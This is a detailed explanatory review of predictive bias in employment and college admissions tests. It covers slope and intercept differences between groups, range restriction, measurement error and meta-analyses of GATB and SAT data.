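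The method is still useful when the test predicts well and the groups' regression lines are far apart, as in a hypothetical case that Aguinis and Smith constructed. Predicted ratings on a five-point scale rise by 0.05 per test point for the majority group and by 0.033 for the minority group, and the employer requires 3.91. The common cutoff admits 12.2 per cent of the minority group, and 11.2 per cent of the group are admitted with predicted ratings below the standard. Minority applicants right at the cutoff average only 3.33. A validation study with 80 majority and 20 minority employees would detect that slope difference less than a fifth of the time. Low power is therefore a serious worry for an ordinary employer with a hundred ratings and a test that predicts well, though Rotundo and Sackett's data illustrate it poorly.

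### Pooling the studies

If single studies are too small, researchers can combine them, as the commentary *Using Meta-Analysis to Increase Power in Differential Prediction Analyses* (Borneman, 2010) proposed. A meta-analysis averages the estimates from many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, so that chance errors tend to cancel. It also avoids the mistake of counting significant results, which treats a result that narrowly misses significance in a small study as evidence of no difference. The National Research Council's committee had done something similar when it averaged its t-ratios.

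Aguinis and colleagues also recommended meta-analysis, but they knew of no peer-reviewed one on predictive bias, and they explained why it is hard:

- **Units.** A slope depends on the scales of the test and the criterion. A difference of 10 between slopes means one thing when supervisors rate people from 1 to 7 and another when the criterion is monthly sales in dollars. Converting everything to standard deviations requires each group's standard deviations, which only about a fifth of published articles report.
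- **Other predictors.** The estimated bias changes with whatever else is in the equation. Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003) tested personality measures on US Army data and found intercept differences in 45 analyses and slope differences in seven. When they added a measure of general ability to the equation, the conclusion changed in 32 of the intercept cases and three of the slope cases.
- **Corrections.** Averaging does nothing about errors that push every study the same way. Unreliable tests flatten slopes in all of them, and in 2010 there was no accepted way to correct the product term in the Cleary test for this. One could estimate what the difference would be with perfect measures and no range restriction, but no actual study comes close to those conditions.

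Later work has dealt with the first of these better than with the others. Psychologists can now measure predictive bias with a standardised effect size called *d*-mod, which Morris (2023) gives as an example, in a guide to meta-analysis, of a statistic designed for one research question. It takes the gap between the two groups' regression lines at each test score, averages it over the scores that focal test-takers have, and divides by the standard deviation of the criterion, so the result means the same whether the criterion is ratings or sales. In *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, Dahlke and Sackett updated the methods for calculating such effect sizes so that researchers could pool them. Using data from the College Board, which also funded the work, they found that the familiar pattern held across samples.

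A small *d*-mod does not show that the slopes are equal, because the index averages the gap between the two lines. Lines that cross can have large gaps of opposite sign at the two ends, which nearly cancel in the average. Aguinis and Culpepper complained that Dahlke and Sackett had described the index as a complement to the Cleary test and then used it to judge whether bias was present. A meta-analyst who wants to know about slopes has to pool the slope differences themselves and also ask how much they vary. If the focal group's line is steeper in some jobs and shallower in others, the average slope difference can be zero while the common line is wrong in most jobs.

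The alternative to pooling is a single very large sample. Few employers have one, but universities do. Aguinis and Culpepper reported that a model with different slopes and intercepts fitted best in every college cohort they examined.

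## If a test correlates less with performance in one group, must the slopes differ?

Psychologists have far more data on correlations than on slopes, because validation studies almost always report a test's correlation with job performance but seldom report each group's standard deviations, which are needed to compare slopes. The correlations tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic test-takers than for White ones. A lower correlation is evidence of a different slope only when combined with the standard deviations.

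### Why validity and slope can come apart

A group's slope is its validity multiplied by the ratio of two spreads:

slope = validity × (standard deviation of the criterion ÷ standard deviation of the test)

Groups with different validities can therefore have the same slope if their ratios differ in the opposite direction, and groups with the same validity can have different slopes. The table shows four hypothetical groups with the same average score and the same average rating. The typical error is the standard deviation of actual ratings around the line, which equals the standard deviation of the ratings times √(1 − validity²).

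| Group | Validity | SD of ratings | SD of scores | Slope | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| More varied ratings | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Bunched scores | 0.40 | 0.945 | 0.756 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Compressed ratings | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The test has lower validity in the group with more varied ratings and in the group with bunched scores, yet an employer could use the reference line for both without predictive bias. The group with compressed ratings has the same validity as the reference group, but the reference line would overpredict its high scorers and underpredict its low scorers. Slopes differ in the same proportion as validities only if the groups have the same ratio of the standard deviation of ratings to that of test scores. The National Research Council's committee explained in 1989 that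 validities and prediction equations can differ independently, and it considered the equations more important.

### How large are the validity gaps?

In the 1970s psychologists mostly counted significant differences between groups' validities, found few, and lost interest. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests* (Berry, Clark and McClure, 2011), a meta-analysis of ability tests in jobs, education and the military, revived the question. The average correlation with performance was 0.33 for White test-takers (903,779 people), 0.24 for Black test-takers (112,194), 0.30 for Hispanic test-takers (51,205) and 0.33 for Asian test-takers (80,705). The average was higher for White test-takers than for Black or Hispanic test-takers under almost every condition with a sizeable number of studies.

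The Black-White gap of 0.09 is misleading as a guide to hiring, because the military studies account for much of it. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, give the figures for each setting:

| Setting | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian employment | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Education | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
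| Military | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Besides having different employers, the military studies mostly used training grades as the criterion, while most civilian job studies use supervisors' ratings. The employment figures also overlap with earlier evidence, because much of the data came from a 1987 government comparison of GATB validities, and the National Research Council's committee used largely the same studies when it found average validities of 0.19 and 0.12.

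Some individual studies find the opposite. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* covers 972 garment workers who took the GATB, and it uses an objective measure of their performance. The test correlated more strongly with performance for Black workers than for White workers. The paper concludes that an employer using a common cutoff would underpredict the performance of Black applicants. However, a stronger correlation alone does not produce underprediction, which depends on the slopes and intercepts.

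### Could hiring itself produce the gap?

Berry and colleagues used raw correlations, which range restriction lowers. A single cutoff leaves less variation in scores among those hired from the group with the lower average, so the correlation will fall more for Black employees even if the test works equally well for all applicants.

Roth and colleagues simulated this. They generated scores for White and Black applicants from bell curves with the same spread but different averages, and generated performance so that the test had the same validity in both groups. They then hired from the top down and calculated the validity among the people hired. They varied the share of applicants hired from 10 to 90 per cent, and took the gap in average scores and the true validity from earlier meta-analyses. These are their results when the employer hired half of a million applicants, a fifth of them Black:

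| Type of job | Gap in average scores (d) | True validity, both groups | White validity among hires | Black validity among hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Medium complexity | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| High complexity | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| All jobs | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Across the simulated conditions, the gap was usually between 0.03 and 0.07, at least as large as the real gaps in jobs and colleges. It appeared even when the employer turned away only one applicant in ten. The simulated employees resemble the group with bunched scores in the first table, because the slopes were equal among applicants and stayed equal among those hired.

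They also simulated a test whose true validity was higher for Black applicants (0.45) than for White applicants (0.40). When the employer hired half the applicants, the observed validity among the hires was 0.02 higher for White employees. A small observed gap can therefore have the opposite sign from the true one.

The way researchers correct for range restriction can also create a false difference in validity between groups. A common method uses one ratio for both groups, the spread of scores among all hires divided by the spread among all applicants. In the low-complexity jobs, this gave corrected validities of 0.32 for White and 0.25 for Black workers, although the true value was 0.30 for both. Correcting each group with its own ratio gave 0.30 for both.

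The simulation shows that range restriction could produce the civilian gaps. Whether it did depends on how employers hired people and on the spread of real applicants' scores, and both are in doubt. Roth and colleagues modelled only employers that select on the test itself. In most GATB studies, researchers tested people who already had the job, and the method used to hire them would usually have narrowed their GATB scores less than selecting on the GATB would have.

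The assumption of equal spread among applicants also fails in some of Roth and colleagues' own data. They applied hypothetical cutoffs to four sets of real applicants, including more than 100,000 people seeking professional jobs at a federal agency. A cutoff that admitted 60 per cent of these applicants reduced the Black standard deviation to 21 per cent of its original size and the White one to 36 per cent. Because the Black applicants' scores had been much more spread out to begin with, the standard deviations above the cutoff were almost the same, at 2.7 points for Black and 2.8 for White applicants. If the two groups had the same regression line and the same scatter around it, their validities would also have been almost the same. Among college applicants who took the ACT admissions test, by contrast, admitting the same percentage left a Black standard deviation about a quarter smaller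 than the White one, so the Black validity would be lower there even if the regression line and scatter were the same.

Berry, Cullen and Meyer (2014), in *Racial/Ethnic Subgroup Differences in Cognitive Ability Test Range Restriction*, looked for unequal range restriction in hundreds of validity studies with more than a million people. In college admissions and civilian employment, the groups had about equal range restriction. Black test-takers had more than White test-takers only in the military, the one setting where Roth and colleagues could not reproduce the gap. After correction for range restriction, validities for Black and Hispanic test-takers were still 11 to 18 per cent lower than for White test-takers.

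Roth, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Who r u?*, then criticised corrections that use data from people already in jobs as a stand-in for applicants. Suppose the standard deviation of Black applicants' scores is 10, but it is 6 among Black employees generally and 5 in the job under study. The true ratio of the job's standard deviation to the applicants' is 0.5, but a researcher who has only employees' scores will calculate 0.83 and conclude that there was little range restriction. In their simulations, such corrections produced validity gaps where none existed, and data on the ACT as a predictor of academic performance showed similar errors. Their objection is sound, but employers rarely keep or share the applicant data needed to settle the matter.

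### What the ratios of standard deviations show

Roth and colleagues' explanation can be tested without data on applicants. When an employer hires on the test, the spread of scores shrinks much more than the spread of performance, so the ratio of performance spread to score spread in the slope formula rises by enough to offset the fall in validity. In the low-complexity simulation, the ratio among hires is about 1.5 for White workers and 2.0 for Black workers, and both slopes come out at 0.30. If this kind of restriction explains the validity gaps in real studies, the groups' ratios should differ enough to account for them.

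Berry, Barratt and colleagues (2014), in *Can racial/ethnic subgroup criterion-to-test standard deviation ratios account for ...*, used data from more than a million people to investigate why one line of research kept finding that validities differ between groups while another kept finding that slopes do not. Differences in the ratio of criterion to test standard deviations generally accounted for only a relatively small part of the validity gaps. This is evidence against the view that selection on the test produced most of the gaps, though selection on something else, such as an interview, can change the slopes as well as the validities and would be harder to detect.

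It also means that most of the validity gap probably carries over to the slopes. But the gap in civilian jobs is small. If the ratios were equal, predicted performance would rise by 0.19 standard deviations per standard deviation of test score for White workers and 0.16 for Black workers. Few validation studies could detect a difference of 0.03, so both lines of research can be right.

A slope difference that small would hardly affect the direction of the prediction errors, either. In the GATB studies, the regression line for Black workers was typically a little under a quarter of a standard deviation below the line for nonminority workers. If that is the gap at the average score, lines with slopes of 0.19 and 0.16 would cross between seven and eight standard deviations below the average, where there are no applicants, so a common line would overpredict Black workers' performance at every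 realistic score. Berry and colleagues judged that slope differences of this size were unlikely to cause underprediction for Asian, Black or Hispanic test-takers, although researchers still dispute the direction of the error for Hispanic workers.

### The SAT

Colleges have better records of their applicants than employers do, but college grades are a flawed criterion because students choose their own courses. A B average in physics does not represent the same performance as a B average in an easier subject. In *Effects of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination on Differential Validity*, Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel (2019) calculated the correlation between SAT scores and grades separately within each course that students from all four ethnic groups had taken, then used these correlations to estimate how well the SAT would predict grade averages if everybody took the same courses. They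 also corrected for range restriction with each group's own applicant data, using high-school grades as well as SAT scores. Their data covered 363,004 students at 107 American institutions, and the College Board, which owns the SAT, funded the research.

| Group | First-year grades, raw | First-year grades, corrected | Four-year grades, raw | Four-year grades, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
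| Black | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Asian | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

For first-year grades, the corrections nearly closed the Black-White and Hispanic-White gaps. The remaining Black-White gap of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the data are also compatible with a true gap as large as the raw one. For four-year grades, the corrections produced a significant Black-White gap of 0.05. The gaps between Asian and White students and between men and women widened for both outcomes. For first-year grades, the corrected validity was 0.51 for men and 0.59 for women.

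In an earlier study, *The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity*, Berry, Sackett and Sund (2013) applied the same two corrections to SAT data on more than 140,000 students, but found that they widened the validity gaps for Black and Hispanic students. They calculated that the slope differences would grow as well. The two studies therefore conflict on whether range restriction and course choice hide a validity gap or create one. Sackett worked on both, and Dahlke and colleagues could not determine whether changes in the student population, the cohorts or the applicant data explained the discrepancy.

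### Lower validity with equal slopes

Suppose that two groups have the same regression line but the test is less valid in one of them. Predictions for that group are not systematically too high or too low, but the employer makes more mistakes in both hiring and rejecting its members. If an employer hires everyone with an above-average score and validity is 0.50, a third of the people who would have performed above average are rejected, and a third of those hired perform below average. With a validity of 0.40, both shares rise to 37 per cent.

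The reason for the lower validity also affects how accurate predictions are. If the group's ratings are more varied, as in the second row of the first table, predictions are less accurate at every score. If its test scores are less spread out, predictions at a given score are as accurate as in the reference group, and the employer makes more mistakes only because more people are close to the cutoff.

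When a test's validity is low in both groups, a lower validity in one of them reduces accuracy only slightly. In the GATB data, validity was 0.19 in one group and 0.12 in the other. If ratings vary equally in both groups, that difference increases the typical prediction error by only about 1 per cent. The National Research Council's committee found that the typical error was larger for Black workers in 40 of its 72 studies and smaller in 32, a split that chance alone would often produce.

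The 1985 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the committee quoted, listed unequal typical errors, along with unequal slopes and intercepts, as a source of biased selection decisions. The Cleary test does not check for unequal typical errors because it compares only the groups' average performance at each score.

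## Are intercept differences real, or a product of imperfect tests?

The Cleary test compares people with the same score, but those people may differ in ability. Every test contains some error, and that error alone can give two groups different regression lines. This casts doubt on the better-supported part of the traditional position, the claim that a common line usually overpredicts minority performance. Aguinis and colleagues argued in 2010 that many of the intercept differences behind that claim are exaggerated and that some do not exist.

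### How measurement error lowers a line

Suppose performance depends on true ability in exactly the same way in two groups: Y = 0.5T + e. T is a person's true ability, meaning the score the person would average over many retakes of the test. It averages 0 in the reference group and -0.8 in the focal group, so average performance is 0 and -0.4. An employer cannot see T and has to use the score X, which is T plus random error. The test has a reliability of 0.80 in both groups. An analyst who has only the scores will find these lines:

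1. As before, a reliability of 0.80 flattens a true slope of 0.5 to 0.4, here in both groups.
2. A regression line always passes through the group's average score and average performance. For the reference group both are 0, so the intercept is 0. For the focal group they are -0.8 and -0.4, so the intercept is -0.4 - (0.4 × -0.8) = -0.08.

The focal line is therefore 0.08 lower at every score, although the lines for true ability are identical.

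Luck explains why. Take two applicants who both score 0. That is an average score in the reference group, so the reference applicant was as likely to be lucky as unlucky. In the focal group it is 0.8 above average, and people who score far above their group's average have, more often than not, had some good luck. With a reliability of 0.80, luck accounts for a fifth of the distance on average, or 0.16. The focal applicant's expected true ability is therefore -0.16, and expected performance is half of that, -0.08. In general:

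intercept difference = true slope × (1 − reliability) × difference in average true ability

Measurement error produces no intercept difference if the test is perfectly reliable or the groups have the same average. Otherwise it always pushes towards overprediction of the lower-scoring group, so it cannot explain underprediction of that group. Doubling the test's length would raise its reliability from 0.80 to about 0.89 and cut the difference from 0.08 to 0.04. Hiring on the test does not remove the difference, because employees with a given score include the same mix of lucky and unlucky people as applicants with that score.

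Statisticians have known about this since at least 1971, when Linn and Werts warned in *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement* that researchers can reach wrong conclusions if they ignore measurement error when adjusting a comparison between groups. In another paper that year, they used examples and graphs to show how this affects studies of test bias. Aguinis and colleagues gave a proof in 2010 and extended it to samples of people an employer had already selected.

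### How often would an analyst find a difference?

In Aguinis and colleagues' worked example, the test would correlate 0.50 with performance if both were measured without error. The test's reliability is 0.80, a fifth of the people belong to the focal group, and that group scores one standard deviation lower. Group membership then appears to explain about 0.2 per cent of the variance in performance, though it explains none once true ability is taken into account. A study of 250 people will find a significant intercept difference 11.7 per cent of the time instead of the nominal 5 per cent, and a study of 1,500 people will do so 45.8 per cent of the time.

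They attribute the 46 per cent to "chance alone", but chance produces false alarms only about 5 per cent of the time, whatever the sample size. The rate rises with sample size because the regression lines for observed scores really do differ, and a larger study is more likely to detect the difference.

In the main simulation, the false-positive rate averaged 9 per cent across the conditions with no true difference in slopes or intercepts. Across all conditions, the true intercept difference explained an average of 6.5 per cent of the variance in performance, but the sample estimates averaged 11 per cent, or 69 per cent too high.

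Measurement error does not account for all of that 69 per cent. In one condition, the groups had the same average score, so measurement error could not have moved the intercept. The reliabilities were 0.90, and only the top half of scorers remained in the data. The true effect was 3 per cent of the variance, but the estimate from the samples was 8.3 per cent. It was higher because every condition with an intercept difference also had a slope difference of the same size. The reference group's line was both higher and steeper, so the gap between the lines widened as scores rose. The top half of scorers average about 0.8 standard deviations above the applicants' average, where the gap is nearly 1.8 times as wide, and the variance it explains grows roughly with the square of the gap. The estimate was therefore about right for the people in the data, though too high for applicants as a whole.

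A smaller simulation in the same paper separates the two influences. It had no intercept difference at the applicants' average score, and the test's reliability was 0.90 or 0.95. When the slopes were equal, the false-positive rate never exceeded 8.2 per cent, even with 1,000 people. When a slope difference explained 4 per cent of the variance and only the top 40 per cent of scorers remained, the rate reached 82 per cent.

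An analyst who sees only high scorers may report parallel lines with the focal group's lower, when the lines actually cross at the applicants' average. If the employer later lowers its cutoff below that point, it will underpredict the performance of the newly eligible focal applicants. But the GATB studies gave no evidence that slope differences this large were common.

### How much of the real gap does this explain?

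Rotundo and Sackett put the reliability of GATB scores between 0.80 and 0.90. The slope for nonminority workers was about 0.19, and Black test-takers scored about one standard deviation lower. With these values, the formula above implies that measurement error would lower the Black workers' line by 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations of the ratings. The National Research Council's committee found a median gap of a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliability would have to be about 0.45 for measurement error to produce all of that gap.

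The number of significant results supports the same conclusion. The committee looked for intercept differences in 70 studies and found significant ones in 26. If the gap were 0.02 to 0.05, a study of average size would find a significant difference about 6 per cent of the time, so we would expect about four in the 70 studies. A gap of 0.23 would produce about 25.

Measurement error was a minor cause of the intercept differences in these jobs, because the GATB predicted ratings too weakly for error in its scores to shift the regression lines much. The worked example in the 2010 paper assumed a much more valid test.

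Error matters more in college admissions, where tests predict better. Culpepper, Aguinis, Kern and Millsap (2019) modelled the error in admission scores directly, and Aguinis and Culpepper report that nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences were then no longer significant. A difference can lose significance either because the corrected estimate is smaller or because it is less precise.

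In the doctoral dissertation *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, Dahlke (2019) rejects the argument that artefacts could have produced the historical pattern, using admissions data and a new simulation of the features of selection systems that could distort the results.

### Is "artefact" the right word?

For a researcher who wants to know why people perform as they do, the intercept difference in the worked example is a product of the imperfect test. Focal workers in the example perform as well as equally able colleagues. A researcher who finds the focal line 0.08 lower might wrongly conclude that they perform worse, and might look for the cause in their training or their supervisors.

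An employer, however, has to make decisions from the scores people actually got. In the example, focal employees perform 0.08 lower on average than reference employees with the same score, so predictions from the reference line are too high by that amount on average. SIOP's definition of predictive bias covers this kind of error. The intercept difference that the analyst calls a "false positive" is therefore real for the test the employer is using, even though there is no such difference between employees of equal true ability.

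Psychologists already reason this way about validity. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) describes the goal of validation as estimating "operational validity" among applicants, using a criterion free of measurement error. Researchers correct for measurement error in the ratings because employers care about actual performance, but they don't correct for it in the test because employers have to hire on test scores, not true ability. It would be odd to include the test's errors when judging its validity but remove them when judging its predictive bias.

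But overprediction of this sort is a poor reason to say that a test favours the focal group. In the example, a focal applicant and a reference applicant with the same true ability have the same chance of clearing any cutoff, and the intercept difference exists only because the groups' averages differ. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives two theorems on when intercepts can differ even though neither the tests nor the criterion mismeasures either group.

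Removing the error would also be awkward. Using a separate line for each group would make predictions slightly more accurate, but the employer would be marking people down for their group. The most accurate prediction for an applicant who scores 0 is -0.08 in the focal group and 0 in the reference group. The focal applicant's prediction is lower only because other members of that group scored lower.

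### Predictors left out of the equation

An intercept difference can also appear because the equation omits something that affects performance. Suppose performance equals 0.3 times conscientiousness plus 0.3 times ability, plus chance, in both groups. The two traits are unrelated, the groups are equally conscientious, and the focal group's ability averages 0.8 lower. If an employer tests only conscientiousness, the two groups' regression lines will be parallel, with the focal group's line lower by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The questionnaire will seem to have an intercept bias, although conscientiousness matters equally in both groups. If the employer adds a perfect measure of ability to the equation, the gap disappears. If the ability test has a reliability of 0.80, a gap of about 0.05 remains.

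Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003), in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, call this the omitted variables problem. It explains why most of the intercept findings in their Army data changed once they added general ability to the equation. The direction of the shift depends on the omitted trait. If the focal group had more of it, a common regression line would underpredict that group's performance.

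Measurement error is a special case of the same problem. In the earlier example, the focal group has on average 0.16 less true ability than others with the same score, and the equation has no term for the ability that the score does not capture.

Sackett and colleagues' result is a good reason to test the whole selection procedure, as Dahlke and Sackett did in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*. If an employer uses both a personality questionnaire and an ability test, we can't tell much about bias in its decisions from the questionnaire alone. The argument does not help an employer that uses only the questionnaire. Its predictions are wrong by 0.24, and closing the gap with data the employer never collects explains the error without correcting it. Some added data doesn't even explain the error. If biased supervisors had rated the same people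 in an earlier job, adding those ratings could shrink the gap and leave the bias in place.

After correcting for measurement error, about 0.2 standard deviations of the GATB gap remain. To explain this, a single omitted trait would have to raise ratings by 0.2 per standard deviation and differ by a full standard deviation between Black and nonminority workers with the same test score. That would make it about as predictive as the GATB and about as unequally distributed. Several smaller differences could together explain the remainder, and so could biased ratings, which the committee did not rule out.

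### Splitting the difference into its causes

Aguinis and Culpepper put these causes into one pair of equations. For each group:

- observed slope = (true slope × reliability) + omitted-variable term
- observed intercept = true intercept + (true slope − observed slope) × average true ability

The true slope and intercept describe the line that links performance to true ability. The omitted-variable term is positive if, within the group, abler people tend to have more of the other things that raise performance, and negative if they tend to have less. If the groups differ on average in those other things, as in the conscientiousness example, the difference appears in the true intercept.

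The table applies the equations to the earlier example. In every row, the reference line is Y = 0.4X and the focal group's true ability averages -0.8. Each row after the first changes one more feature of the focal group. The last two columns show the error from using the reference line at the focal group's average score and at a score of 1.

| What differs in the focal group | Slope | Intercept | Error at -0.8 | Error at 1 |
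|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability only | 0.40 | -0.08 | 0.08 too high | 0.08 too high |
| Also reliability of 0.70 | 0.35 | -0.12 | 0.08 too high | 0.17 too high |
| Also true slope of 0.40 | 0.32 | -0.06 | none | 0.14 too high |
| Also omitted-variable term of 0.05 | 0.45 | -0.04 | 0.08 too high | 0.01 too low |
| Also true intercept of -0.10 | 0.40 | -0.18 | 0.18 too high | 0.18 too high |

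If the test is less reliable or the true slope is shallower for the focal group, that group's regression line is flatter and overprediction is worst among its high scorers. Overprediction in the GATB studies also grew with the score, but we can't tell from that pattern alone which of the two was responsible, or whether either was.

The same difficulty affects every use of the Cleary test. The test produces two figures, a slope difference and an intercept difference, but five factors in the equations can cause them. Researchers can measure two of the five, the test's reliability and the average score in each group. Estimating the true slopes, true intercepts and omitted-variable terms requires extra data or a statistical model of the errors.

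### The proposed social causes

Aguinis and Culpepper then suggest what might explain each statistical cause, but their paper does not test these hypotheses or estimate how much each mechanism contributes. They propose that future research start by examining the mechanisms' relative importance.

Aguinis and Culpepper hypothesize that the cultural differences Ogbu described make the focal group's scores less reliable by adding measurement error. Dahlke and Sackett did find lower reliability for Black students than for White students, but that does not show what caused the difference. Aguinis and Culpepper also cite a study of about 110,000 students at six universities. Among those who began college intending to take a science or engineering degree, White men had a 48.4 per cent chance of finishing one, compared with 35.3 per cent for women from underrepresented minorities. This is a large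 gap in outcomes, but it is not evidence about the reliability of a test.

Recruitment and mentoring programmes are their main example of omitted variables. Many universities offer extra tutoring to students from underrepresented groups, and some consulting firms run summer programmes for them. If such a programme helps everyone in the group by the same amount, it raises the group's regression line and reduces overprediction. If it helps the weakest students most, it also flattens the slope.

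The evidence is better for course difficulty. Grades average 3.36 in education and 2.78 in chemistry, so a group that chooses more lenient subjects will earn higher grades than its scores predict. Young (1990) could predict students' grades more accurately after adjusting them for the estimated difficulty of each course. Whether this raises or lowers a group's line depends on which courses its members take, which varies between colleges.

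Some graders may also be prejudiced against minority students, and others may give them higher grades than they have earned. Of these, only prejudice could help explain overprediction, because generous grades raise the group's regression line.

Their last main hypothesis is that the gap in average scores comes from a mixture of real differences in ability, language proficiency and measurement bias. A real difference in ability, combined with an unreliable test, leads to overprediction, whereas a test on which a whole group scores too low for its ability leads to underprediction. Their equations have no term for this second effect, because they assume that errors average out to zero within each group. Suppose that difficult wording lowers every focal applicant's score by 0.3 without affecting their job performance. In the original example, the focal line would rise by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, from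 0.08 below the reference line to 0.04 above it.

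## What do very large samples of college students show?

Aguinis and colleagues made their case in 2010 with simulated data, so the natural reply was to look for slope differences in a real dataset large enough to detect them. Colleges can supply one because large numbers of students take the same exam and then receive grades on the same scale of 0 to 4. The College Board matches students' SAT scores with the grades that colleges send it, and it also has the scores of each college's applicants, which researchers need to correct for range restriction. Among enrolled students, SAT scores and high-school grades together correlate at about 0.47 with first-year grades, far more strongly than GATB scores did with supervisors' ratings.

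The total number of students overstates the power of each comparison. A B at one college does not mean the same as a B at another, so researchers fit separate regression lines for each cohort, meaning each entering class at each college. In the College Board's data, the average cohort for comparing Black and White students has about 1,350 people, of whom about 120 are Black. The average GATB study had 87 Black workers, so a single cohort does not give researchers much more power to find a slope difference. They would detect a true difference of about 0.23 (in standard deviations of grades per standard deviation of scores) four times in five, and would usually miss a difference half that size. The advantage of the admissions data is that hundreds of cohorts have the same exam and the same criterion, so researchers can pool them.

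### A small share of the variance

Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, replied to the 2010 paper with data on over 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. Adding group membership to the prediction equation, which allows intercepts to differ, raised the share of variance in grades it explained by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Allowing slopes to differ added 0.1 to 1.3 points. The figures vary with the groups and with the corrections for range restriction and measurement error. Plots of the regression lines showed overprediction for Black and Hispanic students and underprediction for women. Mattern and Patterson described the predictive bias as minimal.

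Aguinis and colleagues later reproduced the correlations behind these results. Squaring them gives the share of the variance that each equation explains, here for SAT scores and high-school grades together, before any corrections:

| Comparison | Scores and high-school grades | Added by group membership | Added by slope differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 21.9% | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
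| Black and White students | 22.4% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Hispanic and White students | 21.5% | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

Much of the last column is probably noise. The equation has four predictors (three SAT sections and high-school grades), so allowing for slope differences adds four product terms. In a cohort of average size, four useless terms would raise the explained variance by about 0.2 points by chance.

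The column for group membership has the opposite problem, because it makes a real gap look trivial. Black students make up about 9 per cent of these cohorts, so a difference that affects only them cannot explain much of the total variance. If their regression line were a quarter of a standard deviation lower, group membership would still add only about 0.5 percentage points to the variance explained.

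Mattern and Patterson worked for the College Board, which is a reason to be cautious about their word "minimal." But they published the underlying summary statistics for every cohort in a 384-page supplement. Aguinis and colleagues extracted the tables from the PDF and matched the reported correlations to within rounding error, apart from a few entries that appear to be copying mistakes. The numbers are therefore not in dispute, and the argument since then has been about how to interpret them.

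### Does the pattern hold at every college?

An average over hundreds of cohorts can hide large differences between them. In *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (2016), Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce used the published tables to test whether predictive bias takes the same form across colleges. They fitted the full equation in each cohort, with separate slopes for the three SAT sections and for high-school grades. They then pooled the coefficients with a type of meta-analysis that estimates the average of each coefficient and how much its true value varies between cohorts, excluding variation due to chance.

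The gaps in the table are differences in first-year grades, in grade points, between students with the same average scores and high-school grades. The range in the fifth column is calculated from the average and the spread, assuming the true gaps follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Cohorts | Average gap | Spread of true gaps (SD) | Range covering 95% of cohorts | Cohorts with a significant gap |
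|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 339 | +0.15 | 0.05 | +0.05 to +0.26 | 81% |
| Black minus White | 247 | -0.19 | 0.09 | -0.37 to -0.01 | 62% |
| Hispanic minus White | 264 | -0.10 | 0.07 | -0.25 to +0.04 | 41% |

Aguinis and colleagues concluded that predictive bias does not generalise across colleges. They argued that it looked minimal in the 2013 analysis only because overprediction of a group's grades at some colleges had cancelled out underprediction at others.

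Their own estimates do not support that comparison for the height of the regression lines. The size of the gap varies, but its direction seldom changes. At some colleges a Black student's grades fall a third of a grade point below those of a White student with the same record, and at others there is hardly any difference. Assuming the gaps are normally distributed, Black students earn higher grades than White students with the same record in about 2 per cent of cohorts, and Hispanic students do so in about 8 per cent. The average gap for Black students is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, based on the spread of grades in a later College Board sample. This is about the same as the median gap in the GATB studies of employees.

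Their case is better for slopes. Averaged over all the cohorts, when SAT scores are equal, an extra grade point in high school goes with 0.46 more grade points in college for White students, about 0.32 for Black students and 0.37 for Hispanic students. Both gaps are far larger than chance would produce. The slope for high-school grades differed significantly between Black and White students in 40 per cent of cohorts, and the slopes for the SAT sections did so in 13 to 19 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance alone.

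Slope differences do exist in these data, but the largest are for high-school grades rather than the SAT. The average Black-White slope difference was close to zero for the three SAT sections. Even after pooling, the margin of error for reading and mathematics was as much as half of the White slope, partly because scores on the sections are so strongly correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

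The slope differences can change the direction of the error for some students. For a Black student with average SAT scores but high-school grades half a point below average, the expected overprediction falls from 0.19 to 0.12 grade points. If the gaps and the slopes vary independently, the prediction for such a student is actually too low in roughly 15 per cent of cohorts, so an admissions officer at one of those colleges would be wrong to rely on the national average.

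Some of the other evidence for variation is weaker than it looks. A graph of the individual cohorts shows predictions that are off by 0.25 grade points in many cohorts, and by 0.5 at extreme scores in a few, but it plots raw estimates, which include chance errors. Aguinis and colleagues also report that in 72 per cent of cohorts the Black-White slope difference for SAT reading was at least as large as the White slope. Chance would produce this in most cohorts, because the estimated differences have a standard deviation of 0.0020 grade points per SAT point and the average White slope is only 0.0004.

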